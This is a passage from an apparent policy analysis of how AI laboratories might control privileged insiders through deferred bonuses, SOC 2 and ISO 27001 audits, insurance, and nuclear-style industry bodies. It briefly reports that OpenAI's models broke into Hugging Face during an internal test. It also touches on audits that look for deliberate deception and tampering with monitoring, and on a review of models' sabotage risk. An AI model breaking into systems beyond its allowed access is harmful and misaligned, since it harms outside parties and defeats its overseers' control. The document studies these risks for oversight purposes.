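British banks operate a bond of this kind because their regulators require it. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold back at least 40% of the bonuses of well-paid staff whose decisions could endanger the bank, and at least 60% of the largest bonuses. If evidence of misconduct emerges during the waiting period, the bank can cancel the unpaid part. Since 2015, regulators have also required banks to be able to claw back bonuses already paid, for seven years after the award, or up to ten for a senior manager under investigation. In principle, a bank can therefore recover a bonus even from a banker who has resigned.

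Because the rules apply to every bank in Britain, a bank cannot attract a rival's staff by promising to pay their whole bonus at once. Under further rules that took effect in 2017, a bank that compensated a recruit for a forfeited bonus had to be able to reduce that compensation if his old employer found that he had misbehaved there. AI laboratories could agree to something similar, but each would have to trust its competitors to investigate honestly and report what they found.

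The rules have cost at least one chief executive £17.8 million. In October 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to fine and ban Jes Staley, who had led Barclays until 2021, for approving a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays then announced that he would lose that sum in bonuses and share awards. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine. Barclays did not have to sue Staley for the money because it had not yet paid him. He had already left and a public authority had already made the finding, so the bank did not face a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's directors or have to judge its own leader alone.

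Regulators respond to competition too. In October 2025 the British authorities roughly halved the waiting period for senior bankers' bonuses, to four years, partly to help London compete with other financial centres.

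## SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates: what customer audits check about privileged insiders

British regulators can order a bank to show that it holds back bonuses, but customers of an AI laboratory have to ask it for evidence that it controls its staff. Corporate buyers commonly ask for a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Both come from outside auditors whom the laboratory hires, and they deal partly with who can access sensitive systems and who checks on those people.

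### What the laboratories hold

OpenAI's *Trust Portal* offers customers a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate covers ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and the company's API, which lets other firms' software use its models. Anthropic lists SOC 2 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate for its commercial products, along with a certificate under ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI systems.

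These documents cover particular products rather than a whole company. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products, and none of them is a training cluster or a store of model weights. Auditors may still examine some machines that hold weights, because the API needs a copy of the model to run and OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes an independent evaluation of the infrastructure behind the API and the business products. The computers on which researchers train unreleased models could easily fall outside the scope of that evaluation. Customers can check this in the full SOC 2 report, which the public cannot read.

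A company may guard its public API well while leaving its weight storage or internal code exposed, a problem Brundage and colleagues call boundary mismatch. They consider ordinary security auditing mature but think methods for assessing the protection of weights are far less developed.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report does not cover the incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The report's period had ended just before, and the models broke in from an internal test, which is not on the report's list of products.

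### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a set of frameworks from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a SOC 2 report, a company's management describes the system and its controls and asserts that the description is accurate. An independent accountant then tests the controls against the institute's Trust Services Criteria and signs an opinion, known as an attestation. The five categories of criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which others to add. OpenAI's report covers all but processing integrity.

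The SOC 2 criteria set goals and let the company choose how to meet them. One requires a company to grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, considering the need to separate conflicting duties. A laboratory that requires two people to approve all access to the model weights and one that relies on a manager's signature on a form could both receive a clean audit opinion.

For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether, on a single date, the description is fair and the controls, as designed, would meet the criteria. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically six to twelve months. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the usual evidence includes system logs, access reviews, incident logs and records of changes to the system. OpenAI's previous report covered only the first half of 2025, and its latest continues from there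 without a gap.

If a control fails a test, the accountant records an exception. A typical exception might be that two of 25 employees kept their logins for a week after they left. Management can add an explanation. The company can still receive a clean opinion if the accountant concludes that it met the criteria overall, so a buyer who reads only the opinion may never learn about the logins.

### How ISO 27001 certification works

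ISO 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the routines by which an organisation identifies its risks, chooses controls and corrects what goes wrong. The organisation decides which parts of its business the system covers. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's annex. Four of these bear directly on privileged insiders:

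- **Segregation of duties:** the organisation separates conflicting tasks, such as requesting access and approving it.
- **Screening:** it vets people before they join and while they work there, in proportion to the risk.
- **Privileged access:** it restricts and manages the powerful accounts that administrators use.
- **Logging:** it keeps logs, protects them and analyses them. The companion guidance, ISO 27002, advises that administrators should not be able to delete logs of their own activity.

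For ISO 27001, a certification body first reviews the documents and then visits to see whether staff follow them. It returns at least once a year and repeats the full audit every three years. The customer receives a one- or two-page certificate, without the list of tests and exceptions in a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

### One administrator in two audits

The table shows what auditors would typically check about an administrator who can open the storage that holds a laboratory's weights. This generously assumes that both audits cover that storage.

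| Subject | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 | What can escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her background | Hiring records for a sample of new staff | Whether the laboratory screens people in proportion to the risk | A bribe she accepts after joining |
| Her permission | Approvals for a sample of access grants | How the laboratory restricts powerful accounts, with some examples | An improper grant outside the sample |
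| Her continuing need for it | Whether managers reviewed access on schedule | Whether reviews take place and lead to corrections | A manager who approves the whole list without reading it |
| Her use of it | Whether logs exist and staff followed up a sample of alerts | Whether the laboratory protects and analyses its logs | Copying that looks like ordinary maintenance |

The last row matters most for theft. No auditor reads everything an administrator typed in a year. If the laboratory vetted her properly, approved her access and reviewed it each quarter, she passes every check on her permission but can still misuse it. Only the laboratory's own alarms are likely to catch her while she is copying the weights. Auditors can check that the alarms exist and that someone responds to them, but they usually arrive months after the copying.

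### What a sample can find

Suppose the laboratory granted access to sensitive systems 400 times during the year, and one of those grants was improper because the administrator gave it to an accomplice without approval. The accountant picks 25 grants at random and compares each with its approval. The chance of picking the improper one is

25/400 = 6.25%.

If there are more improper grants, the accountant is much more likely to find at least one. With N grants, of which k are improper, and a sample of n, the chance is

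1 − C(N − k, n)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Improper grants among 400 | Chance that a sample of 25 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 40 | 93% |

A small sample can therefore reveal that a laboratory hands out access carelessly, but it will probably miss a single deliberate breach. If this audit were the only way to catch the administrator, the threat of losing $6 million in unvested shares would deter her only from a theft worth less than $375,000. Five yearly audits with fresh samples would raise the chance of finding the grant to 28% if it remained on record, but she might need only days to copy the weights.

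An accountant can do better by using software to compare all 400 grants with their approvals. That would expose every grant that lacks an approval, but it would miss any that a manager approved for a bad reason, because the approval would still be on record.

### When a leader approves the exception

The paperwork will usually be in order when the insider is the chief executive. Suppose the rules require two people to access the model weights together, but let him waive this requirement in an emergency. He signs a waiver that lets a loyal engineer work alone for a month. An auditor who finds the waiver sees a date, a reason and an authorized signature, and may conclude that the control worked as management described it.

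ISO 27001 requires the people responsible for a risk to approve the plan for treating it and to accept whatever risk remains, but it sets no maximum for the remaining risk. If a laboratory's leaders accept in writing a weak limit on copying data, they have followed the procedure, although an auditor may question how they assessed the risk.

Management override is a leader's power to set controls aside, and auditors of company accounts must treat it as a risk at every client. SOC 2 auditors look for a check on this power, under a security criterion concerning a board that is independent of management and oversees its controls. They can confirm that such a board exists and receives reports, but this doesn't show that it can enforce its decisions against management. OpenAI's directors were formally independent in 2023, yet their dismissal of the chief executive lasted less than a week.

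### Coinbase's bribed support staff

Criminals bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customer records from Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. The workers had access to the records because they needed them to answer customers' questions. On 11 May 2025 the criminals demanded $20 million to keep the data private.

Coinbase held genuine attestations at the time. The accounting firm Deloitte had issued SOC 2 Type 2 reports for Coinbase Prime, its service for institutional investors, and for the company that holds those investors' assets, according to CoinDesk's *Coinbase’s Prime Broker Platform Receives Industry Attestation Reports* (2022). The breach shows that a company can hold clean reports on some of its services while insiders sell data from another part of the business. It does not show that Deloitte missed anything, because it is unclear whether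 any report covered the support desk for ordinary customers.

Annual audits would also have been slow to catch the theft. A class action alleges that an employee of TaskUs, a contractor that ran support centres in India, began stealing data in September 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Coinbase dated the stolen records back to December. The exchange knew of a theft at a support contractor as early as January 2025 but told customers and regulators only in May, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase delayed revealing data breach that may cost up to $400M*, which relays a Reuters investigation. Coinbase said it had detected improper access in earlier months and promptly dismissed the people involved (Paganini, 2025, *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*). Its own monitoring had worked to some extent, but the details of 69,461 customers had already leaked.

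Coinbase estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, and its *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reported an expense of $307 million for that quarter alone, or about $4,400 for each affected customer. The company was unlikely to recover such sums from support workers. It dropped the contractor's staff who were involved, and in December its chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

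Coinbase had strong commercial reasons to prevent this breach, because the victims were its own customers and it promised to reimburse those the criminals tricked out of their money. A laboratory has less commercial reason to prevent a breach when the victims are outsiders.

### The allegations against Delve

An attestation is also reliable only if the auditor who signs it checks the evidence. On 19 March 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that Delve, a start-up that sold software to prepare companies for SOC 2 and similar audits, fabricated evidence and drafted auditors' conclusions that audit firms signed without checking. According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and contained the same typing error.

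Delve denied the accusations, which remain unproved. It said it was not an auditor and had "never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance, and it attributed the similarities to standard templates. Templates could explain much of the repeated wording, since every SOC 2 report has the same structure, but they would not explain conclusions that someone wrote before seeing the evidence, if that happened.

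The commercial consequences still came quickly. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and customers filed a class action. Several clients, including the software company Lovable, announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Reputational damage can hurt a firm like Delve much faster than it hurt polluters, because customers have little reason to buy assurance from a firm they doubt.

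But the punishment began only after a leak. A buyer who asked one supplier for its SOC 2 report saw one plausible document. If the leaked reports really were copies of one another, only someone who held hundreds of them could have seen the pattern. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable.

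Large laboratories can afford better auditors than a rushed start-up can. Anthropic got its ISO 42001 certificate from Schellman, a certification body that an American accreditation board supervises. But even a reputable auditor depends on the client for its fee, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India found that this arrangement made their reports less truthful.

### What attestations are good for

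The best defence of these audits is that they force a company to do dull work it would otherwise put off. To pass, a laboratory has to keep an up-to-date list of who can open what, cancel the logins of people who leave, review everyone else's access on a schedule and keep its logs. An investigator tracing who copied a file needs that list and those logs, and a fast-growing company that has never faced an audit may have neither. The records raise the chance of catching an insider even if the auditor never notices a theft.

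Customers can also refuse to sign a contract without a SOC 2 report, or reserve the right to leave if the laboratory loses its attestation. Losing one customer would matter little to a large laboratory, but losing the attestation could delay sales to many companies at once. That gives the laboratory's leaders a reason to fund controls they might consider a nuisance. However, the lost sales would penalize the company, while an administrator who steals the weights would be punished only by her employer or a court.

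### Whether customers look any further

Many customers have a right to inspect their suppliers. European data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to allow audits, including inspections. Since January 2025, European banks have had to secure broad rights to inspect technology suppliers that support their critical functions. But contracts often let the supplier answer an audit request by sending its SOC 2 report, and allow visits only in special cases, such as after a breach.

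Clarence Chio, chief executive of the software company Coverbase, argues that purchasing departments demand a SOC 2 report, relax when it arrives and move on. This is his opinion rather than a survey finding, and his company has an interest in persuading buyers to look harder. But the incentives suggest he is right. Suppose a thorough inspection of a laboratory costs $1 million, and the resulting improvements are worth $5,000 to each of its 1,000 business customers. Together the customers would gain $5 million, but no single customer would pay $1 million to gain $5,000.

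A shared report solves part of this problem because the laboratory pays for one audit and every customer can read the results. Customers could also pool their money and send their own inspectors. Either way, customers would mostly ask whether their data is safe, and seldom whether the chief executive can use a model in secret.

Governments have more reason than any other customer to ask about that, since they may have to deal with the consequences. OpenAI already sells versions of ChatGPT and its API that have passed FedRAMP, the programme under which the US government approves cloud services for its own use. Mitch and colleagues considered extending FedRAMP so that federal agencies could buy only from developers with stronger security. They rated the idea medium for security, likely compliance and burden on industry. It would do better than industry-led certification because federal contracts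 are valuable, but a laboratory could avoid the rules by giving them up.

### Stricter audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels, which differ in how deeply auditors investigate and how much they take on trust. The cost estimates are their own, and they acknowledge that the figures are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors could find | What could still escape them |
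|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documents | Staff who do not follow the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence and basic security failures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
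| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Cost is a minor obstacle at these prices. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have paid for a $1 million audit about every 13 minutes. Finding enough experts and persuading laboratories to let them in are harder problems.

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so they would be unlikely to catch the administrator with the weights. One of the first examples was a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage its work. At level 2, auditors would interview staff in several departments and compare decisions with policy. They might learn from the interviews that everybody shares one administrator's password, which no sample of access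 forms would reveal. But they would still assume that the areas they sampled were typical and that the company was not actively deceiving them.

Level 3 comes closest to addressing the chief executive's waiver. Auditors could examine any system and would review major decisions, including exceptions to safety rules, as leaders made them. While an engineer was still working alone, they could ask why he needed to. At level 4 the laboratory would keep logs that nobody could alter without leaving a trace, and several independent teams would make unannounced inspections. Employees could earn a bounty for reporting theft.

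In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Laboratories therefore cannot yet buy the audits that would best restrain their leaders, and those leaders have little reason to want them.

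Auditors at any level would also need somebody to act on their findings. They can refuse to sign, or report that a laboratory denied them access, but they cannot cancel a login or dismiss an executive. Brundage and colleagues want audited companies to stop paying their auditors directly, and think insurers deserve particular attention as an alternative source of funding. An insurer that pays for an audit loses money if the auditor rates the laboratory too favorably.

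## Insurers and frontier AI laboratories: whether underwriting can enforce insider controls

An insurer that covers a laboratory pays when the laboratory's controls fail, so it has an incentive to check them, which an auditor paid by the laboratory lacks. Some legal scholars think this makes insurers useful private regulators. But in 2026 many American insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their policies, and OpenAI reportedly had coverage of up to about $300 million, which is small compared with the harm a stolen model could do.

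### How an insurer can change behaviour

Underwriting is deciding whom to insure, for what and at what price. It gives an insurer four ways to influence a policyholder: pricing, conditions of cover, inspection, and refusal to insure or to pay.

Pricing rewards a client for becoming safer. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each year of making a $300 million claim, the insurer must charge at least $3 million to break even. If two-party authorisation halves that chance, the insurer can take up to $1.5 million off the premium. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers reactor operators' liability, adjusts each plant's premium using a score from its own inspections, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

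An insurer can also make cover conditional on particular controls. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. An insurer could similarly require a laboratory to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights.

Insurers can check by inspection whether clients keep their word. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly visit the plants. Car insurers offer possible discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving, and a study Trout cites found that drivers who accepted became 30% safer.

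Insurers can stop a business altogether by refusing to cover it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude oil by cutting off their liability insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. This worked because nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured ships. An AI laboratory's business customers often expect it to carry ordinary liability and cyber policies, but it can still train a model without insurance.

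An insurer can also refuse to pay a client that broke the policy's terms, but those terms must be precise, because American courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the client's favour.

### Whether insurers regulate or only price

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care, as Shavell noted, which economists call moral hazard. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers have good reason to counteract it, since they keep the savings if a client becomes safer after buying a policy. Insurers set standards and monitor conduct, as regulators do, and investigate what went wrong, as courts do.

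*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, gives historical examples of insurers promoting safety. Philadelphia's first fire insurer, founded in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick. American car insurers set up a safety institute in 1959 that rated how well cars protected people in crashes and lobbied for airbags. All three authors have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so they have an interest in the paper's conclusion. The examples are real, but fire and car insurers had many claims to learn from and often needed governments to turn their standards into law.

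Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disagree in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They point out that an insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a cheaper competitor that spent nothing. They also object to counting deductibles as regulation by insurers, because a deductible is simply uninsured risk, the part of a loss that the client pays itself. They do accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

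A liability insurer can also save money by making its client harder to sue rather than by preventing harm. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about breaches. Hiding information would be especially harmful after an insider breach, because a laboratory that avoids writing down how an engineer copied a file will struggle to prevent another breach.

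Cyber insurers have been more successful at making money than at regulating their clients. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million in insured losses, and NotPetya caused about $3 billion. Yet American cyber insurers' average loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, was only 32.4% that year, lower than in previous years. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and later fell back. He concludes that insurers can price the risk of the whole market, but concedes that this is little evidence that they can price each client's risk.

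Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS agrees that insurers priced the risk without making policyholders control it.

Both accounts can be true. If one in a hundred clients loses $10 million each year, an insurer can charge each a little over $100,000 a year and make a profit without knowing which ones are careless. That works with thousands of clients, but there are only a handful of frontier laboratories. An insurer with five clients cannot rely on averages and would have to examine each one closely, if it agreed to cover them at all.

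### When insurance reduces harm

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sets out when insurance is likely to reduce harm overall. He first looks for reasons firms would take too little care without insurance, since an insurer cannot improve on firms that already take the right amount. He then compares the harm the insurer would prevent with the harm moral hazard would add. For example, if a laboratory relaxed its controls because it was insured, adding $20 million a year to the expected harm, and the insurer's inspections prevented $50 million a year, insurance would reduce the expected harm by $30 million a year.

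Several conditions make that result more likely:

- The clients are a few large firms, which are cheaper to inspect than thousands of small ones.
- The possible harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders. Firms already have commercial reasons to protect their customers.
- The law makes clear who must pay, preferably without anyone having to prove carelessness, so that lawyers have less to argue about.
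- Claims arrive soon after the conduct that caused them. Asbestos claims came decades later, when premiums could no longer influence the companies responsible.
- The insurer specialises in the industry or is a mutual, which its own policyholders own.
- The insurer has few competitors, so others cannot easily take the benefit of its safety research.

Studies of pollution insurance give some support to this list. According to Trout, insurance seems to reduce catastrophic accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but does little to reduce frequent, minor pollution and sometimes makes it worse.

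Frontier laboratories meet the first two conditions fairly well. Trout also asks whether they are judgment-proof as firms, which would give them one reason to take too little care. He tests whether each could pay an unexpected $20 billion, which he considers the most that any company could insure commercially. The table gives his assessment, based on 2025 figures.

| Firm | Financial position in 2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
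|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | Net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars each | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, with large losses | Only if investors supplied more money |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, not yet profitable | Probably not, unless investors supplied more money |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion and backed by Elon Musk | More likely than the other start-ups |

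OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a lot since then, but a high valuation helps only if investors will still buy shares, and a catastrophe could scare them off just when the company needed them. The test is also easier to pass than it looks, because Trout chose $20 billion as the limit of what insurers could cover, not as an estimate of the worst possible harm. A theft that did $500 billion of damage could make even some of the largest firms judgment-proof.

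Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He thinks neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if his company had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times. He puts more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it. His view of Altman and Musk rests on intuition, but it fits the evidence that race pressure changes what laboratories do.

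He therefore recommends compulsory insurance, but only for the few most advanced developers. Each would have to carry at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes and could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. He argues that a broader law, requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI harm, would achieve little because insurers would spread their attention thinly and exclude the worst risks.

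Insurers told Trout that they might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects hardly anyone to offer more than $500 million. He wants governments to encourage the laboratories to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers cover them through a joint pool if the laboratories don't form one. A mutual could borrow engineers from the laboratories, which employ most of the people who understand the risks.

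Trout limits his argument to accidents, because nobody can buy insurance for an attack he intends to commit. "Insurers will never replace the police," he writes. A laboratory can insure itself against lawsuits for guarding its weights carelessly, even if the person who took them acted deliberately. But if its chief executive deliberately uses a model to harm people, the insurer will probably argue that the laboratory itself intended the harm and refuse to pay, so an insurer has little reason to monitor him for such misuse.

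### Exclusions and cover in 2026

In 2026, many American insurers obtained permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 applied and that state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January. W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used. Some insurers may not use their approved exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

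Insurers are cautious mainly because they cannot see how a client uses AI or whether its safeguards exist, and because a defect in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Some specialists offer AI cover, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer.

The laboratories can buy more cover than that, but little compared with what they might owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case that did not involve the theft of a model. That is five times OpenAI's reported cover.

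Both companies have reportedly considered captive insurers. A captive can help a laboratory set money aside, but it is a poor check on the laboratory's leaders because they can control the subsidiary that is supposed to refuse them cover.

AI agents have made the scope of existing policies less certain. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, advisers told security chiefs to check how their policies define a "user". If a user must be an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover damage by an AI agent. If an insider gets an agent to copy files for him, his employer and its insurer could therefore dispute who committed the breach.

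CSIS wants Congress to prepare a public backstop for catastrophic AI losses, like the one it created for terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Private insurers would pay up to a fixed total, called the retention, and the federal government would reinsure losses above it once officials certified the event. If the retention were $5 billion and a certified event cost insurers $30 billion, the backstop would apply to the remaining $25 billion.

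A backstop could persuade insurers to return to the market, but it would also reduce their losses in the worst cases and so weaken their incentive to prevent them. CSIS partly addresses this by proposing that governments license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI risk. It also proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would help insurers set prices. But the main aim of these proposals is to help American businesses adopt AI faster, and controls on laboratory insiders are at most a by-product.

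### Fidelity insurance against dishonest staff

Fidelity insurance, the type of insurance closest to insider controls, is much older than AI. It pays employers whose own staff steal from them, and American insurers now usually sell it as part of a crime policy. Unlike an ordinary liability policy, which excludes harm that the policyholder intends, it covers deliberate acts, but only an employee's acts against the employer. CSIS notes that most companies do not carry a crime policy.

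The usual wording of American employee-theft insurance is poorly suited to the theft of model weights. It covers money, securities and physical property, but commonly leaves out electronic data. It also tends to define theft as taking something in a way that deprives the employer of it, whereas someone who copies weights leaves the originals in place. Most policies exclude indirect losses such as future profits, which would make up much of the cost to a laboratory. An insurer could write broader terms, but it would first have to decide what a stolen model was worth.

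Sabotage raises a similar problem, because an employee who corrupts a training run out of conviction has taken nothing. The policy also pays only the employer, so it does not compensate outsiders harmed by a stolen model.

Fidelity policies also exclude theft by the owners of a business, such as partners, because they could otherwise rob their own firm and claim the money back. A salaried chief executive generally counts as an employee, but some courts have rejected claims where the thief owned and dominated the company so completely that the two were in effect the same. In any case, a chief executive who secretly uses a model for political ends may not have stolen anything from the company, and he can often influence whether it makes a claim.

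One standard insurance term does work as an insider control. Cover for theft by an employee normally ends once a director or officer who is not colluding with her learns that she has committed a dishonest act, even if she committed it before she joined. An employer that keeps her is then uninsured against any later theft by her. A company that hired Anthony Levandowski knowing of his guilty plea would ordinarily need the insurer's written agreement to be insured against theft by him.

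Ending cover for an employee once managers know she has stolen gives employers a reason to check references and remove known thieves, but the pressure to compete with rival laboratories can easily outweigh it. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a star researcher has stolen, that the policy would pay at most $10 million for another theft, and that she has a one in ten chance of stealing again. Losing the cover costs the laboratory at most $1 million in expected payments, and losing her might cost far more. The rule can also discourage managers from investigating a suspicion, because cover continues until they know of a theft.

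Fidelity insurance does little to deter the thief herself, who may be as unable to repay the insurer as Levandowski was to repay Google.

### Why a small policy buys little prevention

A laboratory's insurer would have more reason to prevent theft if its policy covered the harm to outsiders, but the reason would still be limited by the size of the policy. Let H be the harm, L the policy limit and d the amount by which a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a theft. An insurer that looks only at its expected claims will pay for the precaution if it costs less than

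d × L, whenever L is less than H.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the theft of a model would cause $10 billion of harm for which the laboratory was liable, and that the chance of a theft is 1% a year. A team of resident inspectors that cost $5 million a year and halved that chance would spare society $50 million of expected harm a year, ten times its cost.

| Policy limit | Insurer's expected saving each year | Does it pay for the inspectors? |
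|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $1.5 million | No |
| $1 billion | $5 million | It breaks even |
| $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |

An insurer with a $300 million limit would not ignore the risk. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million receive disproportionate attention. The insurer could also make the laboratory pay for the inspectors as a condition of cover, at little cost to itself.

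The laboratory could then refuse the policy. At the prices insurers quoted to Trout, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. OpenAI earned that much in about four to seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. A company of that size would not slow its research much to get a discount on the premium, or even to keep the policy.

The example also assumes that victims could sue successfully. Trout acknowledges that liability law works poorly when harm is spread among many people or hard to trace to a cause. If nobody can bring a claim against the laboratory, a higher policy limit gives its insurer no more reason to act.

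### What nuclear power adds

Nuclear power shows how to raise an insurer's stake. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover American reactors at any price electricity companies could pay, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the Act, the operator of a large reactor must now buy about $500 million of liability cover, which American Nuclear Insurers provides on behalf of a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. Together the two layers provide more than $15 billion of cover.

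The second layer gives each operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants, which is one reason they inspect one another. Under a similar arrangement, five laboratories could each have to pay $2 billion towards a $10 billion loss. A laboratory that might owe $2 billion for a theft at a competitor would want to know whether any engineer there could access the weights alone.

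The act also caps what operators can owe. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the harm an accident can do. They add that an operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would prevent a laboratory from putting all the blame on a thief, so its insurer would have a reason to inspect its insider controls.

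The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance similar to the nuclear industry's. CSIS doubts that this approach would transfer easily. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas thousands of businesses use the same AI models and a defect could harm them all at once. That objection is good for faulty products but weaker for stolen weights, because only a few companies train frontier models and an insurer would know whose controls to inspect.

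Laboratories could set up a pool voluntarily, but the one with the most confidence in its own staff would have the least reason to join. Trout notes that overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance, and he doubts that meaningful cover for AI catastrophes will appear unless policymakers intervene. A statute requires nuclear power operators to buy insurance and to pay for one another's accidents. A similar law for AI could forbid laboratories to train frontier models without cover, and an insurer could then threaten to halt a laboratory's training by cancelling its policy. If the laboratory carried on anyway, only the state could shut it down.

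## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: two industry bodies compared

American reactor operators inspect one another's plants through a private body they founded, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO works alongside a federal regulator that can close a reactor, though its admirers regard it as proof that an industry can police itself. Chemical manufacturers tried something similar with a programme called Responsible Care, but the main studies found no sign that it reduced their pollution. No comparable regulator enforced the programme, and the manufacturers' association expelled nobody for breaking the rules in the first ten years.

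### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. In its *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, the industry proposed that INPO set benchmarks for running a plant well and carry out independent evaluations. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

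The best-known history of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, even the best-run companies. This is a looser use of "hostage" than in contract economics, because the operators had not pledged anything.

An INPO team, which includes experienced staff from other companies, spends about two weeks watching people work and then discusses its findings with the company's chief executive. INPO also rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every plant's score, by name. Showing the scores, like putting the picture on the diamond club's wall, cost almost nothing. It also embarrassed chief executives, whereas most insider controls apply mainly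 to employees.

INPO could also put pressure on operators through insurers and boards. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that insures operators against damage to their own plants, asked to see INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover. If a chief executive ignored a poor rating, INPO's president could complain to the directors who employed him.

Nuclear operators in the 1980s had little reason to refuse one another's help. Most sold electricity at state-approved prices to local customers who had no other supplier, so a company gained almost nothing when another company's plant did badly.

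### Peach Bottom

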